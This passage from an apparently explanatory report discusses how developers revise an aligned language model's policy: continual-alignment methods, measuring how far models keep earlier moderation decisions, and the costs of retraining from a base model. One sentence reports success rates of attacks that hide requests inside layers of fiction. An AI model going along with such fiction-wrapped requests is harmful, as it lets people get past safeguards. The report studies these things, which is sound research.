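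The revision was still far from complete. In the 2025 tests, annotators preferred a fully retrained model to the TRACE model in 68.2 percent of comparisons on the public data and 74.6 percent on the constructed data. When the researchers hid requests inside layers of fiction, attacks succeeded 27.3 percent of the time against the TRACE model and 11.3 percent against the fully retrained one. One would expect this if a cue could still trigger some old responses, but models trained with TRACE may simply have learned the new policy less thoroughly.

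Sorting also requires developers to state the new policy clearly, because fresh ratings alone cannot define it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some people's moral choices depended on fewer features of each case in later sessions. A developer might not want to follow that change, because the earlier choices may reflect more careful thought.

### Checking that a revision has worked

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tried to measure how often a model keeps its earlier decision when given a new policy. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B decide whether to remove or allow medical claims and social media posts, first without a policy and then with a stricter or more permissive one. Stating the policy in the prompt changed between 10.2 and 80.0 percent of the decisions they counted as conflicting with it. Fine-tuning on examples of the policy changed fewer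 decisions than the prompt in six of eight comparisons, although training data was short in three of those six.

These figures probably overstate the resistance. The researchers counted every item the model had originally allowed as conflicting with the stricter policy, and every item it had removed as conflicting with the more permissive one. But the stricter policy on hate speech presumably allows posts that contain neither hate speech nor offensive language. The fine-tuned Llama changed only 5.1 percent of its decisions on such posts, which looks like correct behaviour. It changed 75.0 percent of its decisions on posts with hate speech and 79.2 percent on posts with offensive language.

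A test of a revision therefore needs a correct answer for each item under the new policy. For the dose rule, the test should include questions whose answers have changed, questions whose answers have not, and old questions in their original wording. Withdrawal needs a different kind of test, because the developer has to judge whether the model refers people for good reasons as well as how often it does so.

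### Training the previous model or starting again

A developer can avoid overwriting the old rule by returning to a pretrained base model and repeating the alignment training with revised data. The documents discussed here do not establish whether leading developers do this when they revise a constitution or model specification. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o updates suggests a fresh training run but does not cover how OpenAI incorporates a revised specification into the next model. Kutasov and colleagues' account of Anthropic's constitution training does not settle whether Anthropic returns to a base model or updates the existing one when it revises the constitution.

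In an older example, from 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic periodically retrained both the language model and the model that scored its responses on a mixture of old and new data, according to Zhang and colleagues. The retraining was a way to take in new feedback. It resembles a fresh run, but Zhang and colleagues do not specify which weights each round started from.

A fresh run avoids teaching the old rule and then the new one, because it starts from a base model that has had no alignment training in the old rule. The developer can mix the revised dose answers with the rest of the training data from the start, so those answers do not have to displace an earlier habit. The developer still has to sort the data, since old referrals would teach the old rule again. The base model may also have learned the rule from its pretraining text, for example from published conversations with earlier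 versions.

Retraining from the base model avoids repeating the most expensive stage, but it requires all the alignment data that are still valid, not just a small buffer, and enough computing power to repeat every later stage. Improvements from later updates are lost unless the developer has kept the data used to make them. The new model may also differ from the old one in unintended ways, so the developer has to repeat all the safety tests. Customers who fine-tuned the previous model have to train and test their versions again. Someone who has downloaded only the finished model can't retrain this way without the base model and suitable alignment data.

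Full retraining does not guarantee a better result either. It did better than TRACE and slightly better than COPR, but worse than CPPO, and the CPPO paper attributes this weaker result to unstable reinforcement learning. If the unwanted value comes from pretraining, repeating the alignment training may also leave its source in place. For values that resist lighter methods, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes continuing the pretraining on texts chosen to express the intended value, with fewer texts that reinforce the old one.
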